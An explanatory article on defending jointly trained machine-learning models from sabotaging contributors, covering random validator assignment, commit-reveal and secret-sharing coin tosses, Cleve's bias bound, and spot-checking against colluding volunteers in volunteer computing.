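# Unpredictable validator assignment and collusion resistance in peer gradient checking

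## Why a check on a peer's gradient must be unpredictable

Unpredictable validator assignment helps protect a jointly trained machine-learning model from sabotage by its own contributors. When many people lend their computers to one training run, some of the computers repeat a sample of the others' work and compare results. This deters cheaters if they can't predict whose work will be checked or redirect the checks to someone else's. It deters them less if some of the checkers collude with them.

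*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join and leave without approval. Earlier large runs over the internet mostly admitted only approved participants. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training projects have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, though the largest finished runs it counted had used roughly a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest models of the time.

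### Sixteen volunteers and one model

In a small example, sixteen volunteers train one model, and each volunteer's computer is a peer. Every peer holds a full copy of the model's weights, a long list of numbers. In each training step, a peer measures the model's error on a small batch of examples and computes a gradient, a vector that gives, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little. The peers average their sixteen gradients, and each peer uses the average to shift its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A full run has thousands of these steps.

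Peers can average their gradients without a central server by using all-reduce, a family of procedures that leave every peer holding the average. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses the "butterfly" version in its checking protocol, BTARD. With sixteen peers, each peer cuts its gradient into sixteen parts. Peer 1 collects everyone's first part, averages them and sends the result back; peer 2 does the same with the second part, and so on. The amount of data each peer moves depends on the length of the gradient and hardly at all on the number of peers, whereas a central server would have to receive all sixteen gradients whole.

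A plain average gives any single participant control of the outcome. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) contains the short proof. If the honest gradients are g₁ to g₁₅ and the sixteenth peer wants the average to equal some vector U, it sends

g₁₆ = 16U − (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₅),

and the honest terms cancel. An attacker who does not know the other gradients cannot hit U exactly, but a large enough vector will still drag the average roughly where the attacker wants it. Peers can blunt this crude attack by shrinking oversized vectors before they average; Lidin and colleagues, for example, rescaled every contribution relative to the median size. A limit on size does nothing about a vector of ordinary length that points the wrong way, and Gorbunov and colleagues note that attackers can get around such a limit by pushing a little at a time over many steps.

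Researchers call a peer Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way. This includes both saboteurs and volunteers with faulty graphics cards. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that the Byzantine peers cooperate and know everything except the honest peers' private keys and the internals of the random number generator. They also assume that fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine. In their main experiments, seven of the sixteen peers were malicious.

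The direct way to expose a false gradient is to recompute it. Recomputing every gradient at least doubles the work, which defeats much of the purpose of pooling computers. Mathematical proofs of correct computation exist, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, and cites about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a network with 125 million parameters. So the practical schemes check a few gradients per step. A validator is a peer assigned to recompute the gradient of another peer, its target. With one validator per step, a sixteenth of the group's computing power goes to checking.

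### What a validator needs in order to check

Peers normally pick their training examples at random, and a validator who picked different examples would compute a different gradient even if the peer being checked were honest. The protocol therefore gives every peer a public batch seed for each step, which is a number that a fixed procedure uses to choose the examples. Anyone who has the seed, the data and the current weights can rebuild the batch and repeat the peer's computation exactly.

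The validator also needs a fixed record of what the target submitted, which a hash function provides. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. As NIST, the US standards institute, defines it, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. A peer that publishes the hash of its gradient therefore commits to that gradient and can't later substitute another, because the hashes would differ. The hash is commonly 32 bytes long, while the gradient may be gigabytes.

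Finally, each peer attaches a digital signature made with its private key, and the others verify it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature gives assurance of who sent the data and that nobody has altered it, and the signer cannot plausibly deny signing it later. An attacker therefore cannot publish a false hash in an honest peer's name. If a peer signs two different hashes for the same step, those signed hashes are evidence against it, and in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues the others ban it.

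With these tools, the validator can check a gradient simply by recomputing it from the seed, hashing it, and comparing the hashes. The hard part is the draw, which decides who checks whom.

### Three ways the check fails

Suppose validators check sixteen peers in turn, one per step, and peer 5 is an attacker. Peer 5 knows that a validator will recompute its gradient in steps 5, 21, 37 and so on, so it works honestly in those steps and cheats in the other fifteen of every sixteen. The validators never catch it, even if they make no mistakes. Choosing a peer uniformly at random at each step requires the same amount of computation, but gives each false gradient a one-in-sixteen chance of being checked. If the validators are honest, the chance that fifty false gradients all escape detection is (15/16)⁵⁰, or about 4 percent.

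An irregular schedule can still be predictable. Arun and colleagues describe an earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, in which verifiers re-ran the stretches of training where the weights had changed most. A trainer who knows that rule can keep every false change small to avoid being checked. Even a random draw fails if peers learn the list of targets before they hand in their hashes, because peer 5 can see whether it is on the list before deciding whether to cheat.

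The attacker may also be able to steer the draw. Suppose each of the sixteen peers announces a number from 0 to 15, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 16 determines the target. Whoever announces last knows the other fifteen numbers and can choose any target. Commit-reveal protocols are designed to prevent this by having everyone publish a hash of their number before anyone reveals it. Computing the draw from the gradient hashes, which every peer has to publish anyway, would save the extra messages but let a peer steer the draw again. Peer 5 could wait for the others' hashes, compute the draw, and, if the result is bad, change an insignificant last digit of its false gradient and try again. If seven colluders want the draw to miss all of them, each try has a 9 in 16 chance of success, so they need fewer than two tries on average.

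Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculated how much such retries help a cheater in a related problem, the audit of a private dataset. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the auditors inspect a random 100, the dataset's owner escapes detection with probability 0.35. That probability rises to 0.88 if the owner can secretly make five draws and present the most favourable one.

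The remaining failure can occur even when the draw is fair. Peer 5 now has six accomplices among the other fifteen peers, and the draw names it as the target. The chance that its validator is an accomplice is six in fifteen, or 40 percent, and an accomplice reports that everything is in order without computing anything. In the experiments by Gorbunov and colleagues, a malicious validator likewise never accused its peers.

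Even a perfectly fair draw gives colluders validator slots in proportion to their numbers, so one colluder can be assigned to check another. The draw does keep a colluding peer from knowing, when it commits to a gradient, whether its validator will be an accomplice. If it cheats, it risks being caught, and that risk depends on the share of colluders in the group. An attacker can reduce the risk by posing as many peers, which is known as a Sybil attack, and no improvement to the randomness can prevent this.

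### What an assignment must provide

To prevent the first two failures, nobody must be able to learn which validators will check which targets before the peers have committed to their work, and nobody must be able to bias the assignment. Everyone must also be able to verify the assignment, since otherwise the peers would have to take the other two properties on trust. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of protocols that produce public random values, defines these properties formally. Unpredictability means that an efficient algorithm that has seen all values so far has at most a negligible probability of guessing a future one. Bias-resistance means that such an algorithm cannot guess any single bit of the next value noticeably better than a coin toss, and that no bit favours 0. Public verifiability means that an outsider can confirm a value from published information.

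They add a fourth property, availability, which means that no participant can stop the next value from appearing. Availability helps keep the run going, and it also helps limit bias, because a colluder who can abort every draw it dislikes and force a new one has some control over the result.

For a check to be unpredictable, the random draw must come after peers commit to their gradients. All peers first publish signed hashes of their gradients. The protocol then generates a random number, and a fixed public formula turns it into a list of validators and targets. The recipients of a gradient must also compare it with the published hash, or a peer could commit to an honest gradient and send a false one into the average. Gorbunov and colleagues found that they could merge several of their protocol's synchronization points and run the random draw in the background while peers compute the next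 gradients, provided the draw starts after all the hashes are in.

The audit protocol of Karamuk and colleagues shows how strictly a system has to enforce this order. The owner of the data registers its hashes with several independent servers. The sample is then picked using a value from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals (here every three seconds). The protocol uses the value from two rounds after the round in which the owner signed. If the registration reaches a server too late, the server must refuse it rather than use a later round, and it may never select with a value that is already public.

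Peers need a way to verify that validators were assigned at random. NIST's *Unpredictable Sampling* page illustrates this need with a fruit shipment in a foreign port. The local government tests one crate, finds a dangerous pest and stops the unloading. The fruit rots, and later tests find no other infected crate. The government then admits that an anonymous caller had told it which crate to open. The exporter had no way to tell that test from a random one. Similarly, if a coordinator draws the validators in private, peers cannot tell whether the draw was fair or spared a friend. If the random number and the formula are both public, every peer can work out the same list of assignments and notice when a validator skips its target or checks someone else.

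An assignment with all these properties is still unlikely to catch a peer that rarely cheats. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an audit that inspects each item with probability 0.10 finds at least one of fifty bad items more than 99 percent of the time, but finds a lone bad item only 10 percent of the time. Random checks in training therefore work best together with a limit on the damage one false gradient can do. The limit forces an attacker to cheat repeatedly to do serious damage, which makes the checks more likely to catch it.

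### Where recomputation is possible

The approach assumes that a validator has access to everything the target used. Gorbunov and colleagues restrict their protocol to data that all peers can access, which rules out hospitals training together on confidential records. They also cite a proof that this restriction is hard to avoid. If honest peers hold different data, their gradients differ too, and attackers can hide a shift of about that size, so no training method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate result. The validator also needs the model. In *Agora* (2026), a system for open training on consumer devices, each participant holds only a piece of the model and nobody ever has all the weights, so one peer cannot simply recompute another's full gradient.

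The other assumption is that an honest repetition gives the same answer. This is not true of a whole training run, since two runs from different random starting points end with different and equally valid weights. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a few steps repeated from a committed starting state and a committed sequence of batches do give the same answer, apart from small numerical differences. Those differences are enough to make the hashes differ. They arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. Graphics cards split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different cards split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct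 computation may therefore fail a bit-for-bit comparison. Results can also vary on identical hardware. *DASH* (2026) traces run-to-run variation in one standard gradient routine to additions that happen in no fixed order.

If an honest peer's gradient differs from the validator's by a single bit, the hashes will be entirely different and the peer will look like a cheat. Gorbunov and colleagues ran their language-model test on sixteen cloud machines with the same type of graphics card, but volunteers' hardware would vary much more. Software can force the same order of operations on every machine, but this adds computing time. Arun and colleagues measured an increase of about 60 percent for a language model with roughly a billion parameters on one graphics card. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size so that anyone can reproduce each step exactly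 on quite different hardware, but their run was about five times slower than optimized conventional software. Accepting any gradient close enough to the validator's own takes less computation. It also spares honest peers with unusual hardware, but validators then have to compare the gradients themselves, which are far larger than hashes, and an attacker can make a small false change within the tolerance at every step.

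## Drawing a random number among parties who distrust each other, 1981–1989

Cryptographers began with a single coin toss between two people. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined Alice and Bob, newly divorced and living in different cities, who want to decide by phone who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tosses a coin at her end, he has no reason to believe her when she says he lost.

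In Blum's solution, Alice fixes her side of the toss before Bob makes his call. In the simplest version, they agree on a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and never gives the same output for two different inputs. Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks that it produces the f(x) he received. A right guess counts as heads. Bob can't work out x from f(x) before he guesses, and Alice can't change x afterwards without failing his check.

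This works only if f(x) reveals nothing about whether x is even, and an ordinary one-way function might reveal that. Blum therefore based his full protocol on squares. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks x and sends back the remainder of x² after division by n. Four numbers below n have squares that leave this remainder. The Jacobi symbol, an easily computed quantity, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two, and Bob guesses the symbol of x.

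Suppose n = 3 × 7 = 21, a toy value, and Alice picks 2 and sends 4. The squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21 (5² = 25, for instance). The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob can only guess the symbol of Alice's number, however much computing power he has. Alice could cheat only by claiming to have picked 5 or 16. But 5 − 2 = 3 is one of Bob's secret primes, and 16 − 2 = 14 is a multiple of the other, so if Alice could find either number, she could also factor n. Blum assumed that a thousand of the fastest computers of 1980 could not factor a 160-digit n within five years.

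He offered the protocol as a general tool for cases where someone must use a random number but would benefit from using a different one. A colluder whose accomplices might be checked is in that position.

### From two parties to n

Later versions replace the squares with a hash function and the two people with any number of parties. Gorbunov and colleagues use such a version in BTARD as their multi-party random number generator (MPRNG). It relies on XOR, written ⊕, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. To draw k random bits:

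1. Each peer i picks a random string xᵢ of k bits and a long random string sᵢ, the salt.
2. It broadcasts the commitment hᵢ = h(i || xᵢ || sᵢ). Here h is the hash function, i is the peer's identifier, and || joins strings end to end.
3. Everyone waits until all the commitments have arrived.
4. Each peer reveals xᵢ and sᵢ.
5. Each peer hashes what the others revealed and compares the results with their commitments.
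6. If a peer has not revealed its string, or its hash does not match, the others stop trusting it and repeat the protocol.
7. If everything matches, every peer computes x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ.

Suppose three peers, A, B and C, want to draw one of sixteen targets numbered 0 to 15, which takes four bits. A picks 0110, B picks 1011 and C picks 0101. XORing A's and B's strings gives 1101, and XORing that with C's string gives 1000, which is binary for 8, so the peers check target 8.

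One honest peer is enough to make this result uniform. Suppose B and C collude and only A picks at random. The XOR of B's and C's strings is 1110. Each of A's sixteen possible strings gives a different result when combined with 1110, so each result has a chance of exactly 1 in 16. The same holds for any number of bits k. If y is the XOR of everyone else's strings, the result is x only if the honest peer picks x ⊕ y, which happens with probability 1/2ᵏ.

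The argument fails if B and C can choose their strings after seeing A's, so everyone must commit before anyone reveals. *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults* (Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1985) illustrates the ideal with a room of people who each have a blackboard. They write in the dark, then the light comes on and they all read one another's boards at once, and nobody can erase anything. They can toss a fair coin by each writing a random bit and taking the XOR of all the bits. Commitments serve the same purpose as the dark, hiding each party's choice until everyone has chosen.

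The identifier in the hash prevents a replay attack. Without it, C could copy A's commitment, wait for A to reveal, and then reveal the same string and salt. Any string XORed with itself gives 0000, so the two copies would cancel out and leave only B's string, which B, as C's accomplice, chose in advance. With the identifier, the others hash C's reveal together with the name C, and that hash doesn't match the copied commitment.

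The salt prevents a dictionary attack. A four-bit string has only sixteen values, so without the salt C could hash all sixteen under A's name, find the one that matches A's commitment, and learn A's string before choosing its own. A long random salt makes the list of candidates far too large to search.

The protocol also needs a reliable broadcast channel, which ensures that every peer receives the same messages. Otherwise C could reveal its string to A but not to B, and A and B would disagree about the draw. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2021) note in *Fair Coin Flipping* that every protocol needs such a channel if a third or more of the parties may be corrupt.

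### The last party to reveal

Someone has to reveal last, and that party can work out the result before the others. Once A and B have revealed 0110 and 1011, C can work out that the draw will land on target 8. If target 8 is an accomplice, C can withhold its number and claim that its internet connection failed.

The harm from a withheld string depends on how the others respond. Chor and colleagues considered a rule that treats a missing string as all zeros. Under this rule, C can choose target 8 by revealing its string or target 13 (1101) by withholding it. For a single coin, the rule gives C complete control. C always commits to the bit 1, then reveals it to get the opposite of A ⊕ B or stays silent to get A ⊕ B.

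Restarting with fresh strings is better, but still not fair. Suppose C wants heads and the others allow one restart without penalty. C reveals its bit if the first toss gives heads, and otherwise withholds it to force a second toss. The chance of heads is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and a second such restart would raise it to 7/8. For seven colluders among sixteen peers, one restart without penalty raises the chance that the draw misses them all from 9/16 to 1 − (7/16)², or 81 percent. Gorbunov and colleagues ban peers who abort, so the attacker loses an identity with each restart.

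Blum saw that either party might refuse to complete the toss. Alice might dislike Bob's guess and claim that it never arrived, or Bob might dislike the outcome and claim that Alice never sent x. He proposed that both sides sign their messages and that a judge order them to complete any unfinished toss. Moran, Naor and Segev point out in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that without a judge, Blum's coin is unbiased only if the cheater does not abort early. If the cheater does abort, the honest party can stop without a result. That may be acceptable for a couple deciding who gets the car, but not for a training run that needs a draw at every step.

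### Cleve's theorem

It was natural to hope that a cleverer exchange of messages would solve this. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that for two parties none can. His theorem covers every protocol in which two parties exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit, and in which an honest party must output a bit even if the other one quits. The bias of a bit is the distance between 1/2 and its probability of being 0. If the two outputs agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε when both parties are honest, then a cheater on one side or the other can give the opponent's output a bias of at least

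ε / (4r + 1).

When honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds, the bias is at least 1.2 percentage points. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 125,000 rounds per coin.

The proof compares the bits that the parties would output if one of them stopped sending messages. Let aᵢ be the bit that Alice would output if Bob sent nothing from round i onwards, and bᵢ the bit that Bob would output if Alice sent nothing after round i. Before any messages, a₁ and b₀ are independent, so if they are fair they agree with probability 1/2. By the end, the parties agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. At least one message must therefore increase the probability of agreement, and a cheater can exploit that message.

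Suppose Alice wants Bob to output 0. She plays honestly until round i and then computes aᵢ, her current idea of the result. If it is 0, she sends one more message, which tends to bring Bob's bit into line with hers, and quits. If it is 1, she quits at once and leaves Bob with his older bit, bᵢ₋₁. A second version of this attack aims for 1. The biases of the two attacks add up to

Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁],

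which is exactly how much Alice's message increases the agreement. Bob has two similar attacks in each round, which makes 4r in all. When Cleve adds up their biases, the intermediate terms cancel, and only the agreement at the end minus the agreement at the start remains. One further attack, in which Alice quits immediately, covers the possibility that Bob's starting bit is lopsided. The 4r + 1 biases then sum to at least ε, so at least one of them must be ε/(4r + 1) or more.

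These cheaters run the honest program, look at its forecast of the result and decide whether to quit. They don't break any cryptography, so a stronger hash function doesn't help. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) gives an even simpler attacker that can abort only in a single round fixed beforehand, yet still achieves at least half the bias of Cleve's attacker. To the other party, such an attack would look much like an ordinary lost connection.

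More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve described a protocol that tosses r coins in turn and takes the majority. A cheater who withholds a reveal can shift the count by at most one. This changes the majority only if the count is nearly tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√r. Moran and colleagues later reduced the bias for two parties to about 1/(4r), within a factor of two of Cleve's bound. In their protocol, the parties receive unrelated random bits until a secret round and the same final bit from then on, so a cheater who quits does not know whether that round has come.

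Cleve extended his theorem to larger groups by treating each half of the parties as one player. If half the parties collude, they can bias the output of some honest party by at least ε/(4rsc + 1), where s is the number of parties and c the number of communication channels. With sixteen peers, eight colluders are enough. Protocols against a dishonest majority also exist for larger groups, but they are mostly of theoretical interest. Buchbinder and colleagues proved a guarantee for their protocol, but it covers sixteen parties only if the number of rounds has more than a billion digits.

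### Recovering a withheld value

In 1989, Rabin and Ben-Or proved in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* that a group can carry out any joint computation, including a coin toss, if fewer than half its members are faulty. They assumed a broadcast channel and a private channel between each pair of members. The result holds even if the faulty members have unlimited computing power, and the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small. Cleve's attack fails in this setting because the honest members can finish the draw without the member who quits.

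The basic tool is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir had proposed earlier. In the example above, C's string 0101 is the number 5. Before anyone reveals, C picks a random straight line with height 5 at position 0, such as f(x) = 5 + 3x. C privately gives A the height at position 1, which is 8, and B the height at position 2, which is 11, and keeps the height at position 3, which is 14. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, so one height is compatible with every possible secret, but two heights determine the line. If C refuses to reveal, A and B combine 8 and 11, see that the line rises by 3 per step, and follow it back to 5 at position 0. The draw still lands on target 8, so C gains nothing by refusing.

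Larger groups use a polynomial of degree t instead of a line. Any t + 1 shares determine the secret, and t shares reveal nothing about it. With sixteen peers, seven of them colluding, t is 7, so the colluders cannot learn the secret from their seven shares, and the nine honest peers have one more share than they need to recover it.

A dishonest dealer, the party that hands out the shares, can still make them inconsistent. If C hands B a 12 instead of the 11, A and B will reconstruct the secret as 4, A and C will get 5, and B and C will get 8. The outcome then depends on whose shares the group uses. Chor and colleagues introduced verifiable secret sharing to prevent this. It lets the participants confirm that they all hold valid shares without learning the secret. The computation their method requires grows exponentially with the number of faulty parties, while the computation in Rabin and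 Ben-Or's method grows only polynomially.

Rabin and Ben-Or have the dealer share many random masking polynomials g along with the secret polynomial f. The participants then take turns choosing whether the dealer must publish one of the masks, g, or the sum f + g, and each participant checks the answer against its own shares. Neither answer reveals f. But if a participant's share of f is wrong, at most one of the two answers can fit its shares, so a random challenge exposes the dealer at least half the time. With twenty challenges from each of nine honest peers, a cheating dealer goes undetected with probability at most 1 in 2¹⁸⁰.

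The holders of the shares may lie too. When the group reconstructs A's string, C could announce a false share, and since any two points lie on some line, the group could not tell from A's and B's honest shares alone who lied. The dealer therefore gives C a random number y and its share s, and gives each other participant a random b and the value c = s + by, computed modulo a large prime p. When C announces s and y, the others check the equation. C doesn't know b, so if it changes s, it has a 1 in p − 1 chance of guessing the one new y that fits. The others can't learn anything about s from b and c alone.

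To toss a coin, the members share their random strings in this way instead of publishing hashes. Paul Feldman, who devised a more efficient form of verifiable secret sharing at MIT, lists the fair coin among the problems that a group with this tool can solve simply in one round. A member whose sharing fails the checks drops out before anyone has opened a string, so it doesn't know what the result would have been and gains nothing by dropping out. Once the checks are over, refusing to open a string has no effect.

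The same property makes the scheme dangerous when the honest peers lose their majority. Any eight of the sixteen peers can rebuild a secret, so eight colluders can do it as soon as the honest peers have handed out their shares. If the colluders share their own strings last, they can choose the result. In the commit-reveal protocol, they can only reject draws they dislike.

Newer protocols mostly have the same limits. *RandSolomon* (Freitas de Souza, Tonkikh and colleagues, 2021) compares thirteen random number generators. Twelve tolerate faults in fewer than a half or fewer than a third of the participants. The thirteenth tolerates more, but it depends on a trusted party to create the keys. Some designs use verifiable delay functions, which are calculations that take a long time even on fast hardware. Honest participants can then open a withheld value themselves by waiting, and if the delay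 is long enough, nobody learns the result in time to decide whether to withhold. This avoids Cleve's attack, which requires the attacker to predict the result before the next message is due, but it assumes a limit on the speed of the attacker's hardware.

In protocols that depend on an honest majority, each identity counts as one party, and Gorbunov and colleagues warn that a Sybil attack may produce a dishonest majority in practice. Nine honest volunteers outnumber seven colluders and can draw their validators fairly with verifiable secret sharing. If the attacker registers two more peers, the honest volunteers are only half of the eighteen peers, and Cleve's theorem applies.

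## Spot-checks and colluding volunteers in volunteer computing, 2001–2012

By 2001, large projects already ran on strangers' computers, but a central server that everyone trusted managed the work. Researchers call this arrangement volunteer computing. The server splits a large computation into independent jobs, hands them out and collects the answers. The best-known project was SETI@home, whose volunteers' home computers searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Zandonella (2001) gave its membership as 2.7 million.

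According to The New York Times, volunteers who cheated appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1 percent of SETI@home's jobs, but David Anderson, who coordinated the project, estimated that in some months half of its resources went into finding them. The cheats earned no money and seem to have wanted only a high place in the project's public ranking of contributors. *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (Staab, 2010) adds that some volunteers returned wrong results by accident, because they had modified the software and made programming mistakes.

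SETI@home responded by sending each piece of data to several volunteers and comparing their answers. If a server waits for two matching answers, it at least doubles the work, even when all the volunteers are honest. In *Volunteer Computing*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Sarmenta (2001) calculated how much protection this gives. Suppose a fifth of the volunteers are saboteurs who always return matching false answers. A false answer wins if at least two of the first three volunteers are saboteurs, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. Even if the server waits for six matching answers, more than 1 percent of the results will be wrong. Voting works much better when saboteurs are rare: if they make up 1 percent of the volunteers, waiting for two matching answers cuts the error rate to 0.03 percent.

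### Jobs with known answers

Sarmenta proposed spot-checking as an alternative that requires less extra work. Each time the server hands out a job, it chooses with probability q a check job, whose correct answer it already has. If a volunteer gets a check job wrong, the server discards all the answers that volunteer has returned in the current batch and gives those jobs to others. Where possible, it also blacklists the volunteer. Spot-checking multiplies the total work by 1/(1 − q), which adds 11 percent for q = 0.1.

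In his model, a share f of the volunteers are saboteurs, and each of them falsifies any given job with probability s, the sabotage rate. On each job, a saboteur therefore has a probability qs of being caught. If it receives w jobs in a batch, it survives the batch with probability (1 − qs)ʷ. Only the survivors' false answers remain at the end, so with blacklisting the expected share of wrong results is

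ε = s f (1 − qs)ʷ / [(1 − f) + f (1 − qs)ʷ].

The denominator is the share of the original volunteers who are still taking part.

With f = 0.2, q = 0.1 and w = 50, saboteurs who falsify every job have a 0.5 percent chance of surviving, and 0.13 percent of the results are wrong. Saboteurs who falsify one job in twenty survive 78 percent of the time but falsify few results, so the error rate is 0.8 percent. The error rate peaks at 1.7 percent, when saboteurs falsify about one job in five. Without checks, those saboteurs would corrupt 4 percent of the results.

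Sarmenta also proved a bound that holds whatever sabotage rate the saboteurs choose:

ε < f / (1 − f) × 1 / (qwe),

where e is about 2.718. In the example this is 1.8 percent. A saboteur does the most damage by planning about 1/q false answers per batch, here ten, and on average fewer than four of them survive. That number stays the same however long the batch is, so the server can dilute the damage by making batches longer.

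Blacklisting fails if a saboteur can sign up again under a new name. Sarmenta made the pessimistic assumption that saboteurs know when the server has caught them and return at once. Their share of the volunteers then stays at f, and each one's false answers count only if it gave them after it was last caught. The error rate becomes

ε = f (1 − qs) (1 − (1 − qs)ʷ) / (qw),

which is always below f/(qw). In the example, the worst case rises from 1.7 to 3.6 percent. If saboteurs leave of their own accord after every job, w is effectively 1, and the error rate reaches 18 percent, hardly better than the 20 percent without any checks.

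### Credibility

Sarmenta then combined spot-checks with voting. The server estimates the probability that each answer is right, which Sarmenta called its credibility, and keeps giving a job to more volunteers until one answer's credibility reaches a threshold. If the project can tolerate one wrong result in a thousand, the threshold is 0.999.

A volunteer who has not yet been checked has credibility 1 − f. After the volunteer passes k checks, this rises to 1 − f/(1 − f) × 1/(ke) if the server can enforce a blacklist, or to a more cautious 1 − f/k if it can't. With f = 0.2 and no blacklist, credibility is 0.933 after three checks, 0.967 after six, 0.998 after 125 and 0.999 after 200. After 200 checks, the server can accept the volunteer's answer without asking another volunteer to repeat the work.

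Less experienced volunteers have to confirm one another's answers. In one of Sarmenta's examples, volunteers with 6 and 125 passed checks both answer Z, and a volunteer with three passed checks answers M. The server compares three possibilities:

- Z is right and M is wrong, with a probability of about 0.967 × 0.998 × 0.067, or 0.064.
- Z is wrong and M is right, with a probability of about 0.00005.
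- Both are wrong, with a probability of about 0.000004.

The credibility of Z is the first number divided by the sum of all three, which is 0.9992, so the server accepts Z.

Sarmenta simulated 200 volunteers, a fifth of them saboteurs, working through ten batches of 10,000 jobs. With blacklisting and q = 0.1, credibility-based voting reduced the error rate to one in a million with about three times the work of doing each job once, whereas he calculated that plain majority voting would need more than 32 times. When the server also counted each completed vote as a check on the volunteers who took part, the work fell to about 2.5 times, even without a blacklist.

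These savings depend on two assumptions. The first is that any cheating is independent, because the server multiplies the volunteers' probabilities of being wrong. Sarmenta allowed false answers to match but assumed that saboteurs did not agree on which jobs to falsify, and he left coordinated voting to later research. The second is that volunteers can't tell a check job from a real one.

### Volunteers who recognise a check

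Sarmenta noticed that some projects could not meet the second requirement. When volunteers search for the key to an encrypted message, nearly every range of keys does not contain it, so honest and lazy volunteers both report "not found". The server can expose a lazy volunteer only with a range that is known to contain a hit. It may have few such ranges or none, and saboteurs can learn to recognise a reused range. Zandonella describes a Stanford University scheme for this type of search. The server hides fake correct keys in each volunteer's data, and the volunteer doesn't know how many there are, so it must try every key to be sure of finding them all.

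Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, called creating indistinguishable check jobs an open problem for volunteer computing in general. The practical reason, according to Watanabe's doctoral thesis, *Sabotage-Tolerant High-Performance Volunteer Computing Based on Credibility* (2011), is that the server needs a large and varied stock of check jobs with correct answers, and preparing it would take a huge number of reliable machines or a great deal of computing time.

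A volunteer who recognises the checks can answer them honestly and falsify everything else. The server never catches the volunteer, whose credibility keeps rising. After 200 passed checks, the server would assign a 0.999 probability of being correct to answers that are all false.

Watanabe and Fukushi proposed a generalised formula that allows for imperfect checks. If a check is accurate with probability c, a saboteur passes it with probability 1 − cs instead of 1 − s. They combined this with check-by-voting, which develops Sarmenta's idea of using votes as checks. Volunteers who vote with the majority on a real job pass the check, and the others fail. This requires no special check jobs, so there are none for saboteurs to recognise.

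Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues, in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, give the resulting credibility after k passed checks. With c equal to 1 minus the tolerated error rate, it is

1 − f / (1 − f) × max(1/(cke), (1 − c)ᵏ).

The server doesn't know f, so it assumes an upper limit. If 5 percent of votes may be wrong, c is 0.95, and ten passed checks leave only about 5 percent more doubt about a volunteer than ten perfect checks would. The method assumes that the majority is usually right, which colluders can try to prevent.

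### Volunteers who agree on a false answer

If the server sends a job to two colluding volunteers, they can return the same false answer and the server will not detect it. In *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009) studied colluders who cheat only when they know they hold a majority of the copies. They worried that new systems for sharing data directly between volunteers' computers would also help colluders find one another.

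Their formulas show how much collusion helps saboteurs. Suppose that 3.5 percent of volunteers are saboteurs with a sabotage rate of 3.35 percent, figures based on measurements of the most error-prone volunteer machines. If three volunteers do each job and the majority decides the result, saboteurs corrupt about 4 results in a million when they act independently and about 240 when they collude.

Silaghi and colleagues argued that the server needs at least three copies of each job, because an honest volunteer who loses to two colluders at least leaves a disagreement on record. In their method, the server postpones its decisions until it has about thirty answers from each volunteer. It then proceeds as follows:

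1. It counts how many votes went against each volunteer, compares these records statistically, and flags volunteers who lose unusually often. These are mostly saboteurs who cheat without coordination.
2. It looks for votes in which an unflagged volunteer lost, since two colluders may have outvoted an honest volunteer. For each of these jobs, it requests up to two more answers from the volunteers with the cleanest records.
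3. If the new answers overturn the result, it marks the original winners as colluders.
4. It finds the jobs for which all three copies went to marked colluders, and has three volunteers with clean records repeat them.
5. It accepts the majority answer for every job.

They simulated 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 jobs, with three copies of each job, and ran every mix of honest volunteers and saboteurs 100 times. The method reduced the error rate at least tenfold compared with simple voting, usually to below one in 10,000, and required less than one extra copy per job. It identified most colluders who tried to cheat at least 30 percent of the time. The hardest case was a population with 40 percent colluders who tried to cheat only 5 percent of the time, where about one result in a thousand was wrong.

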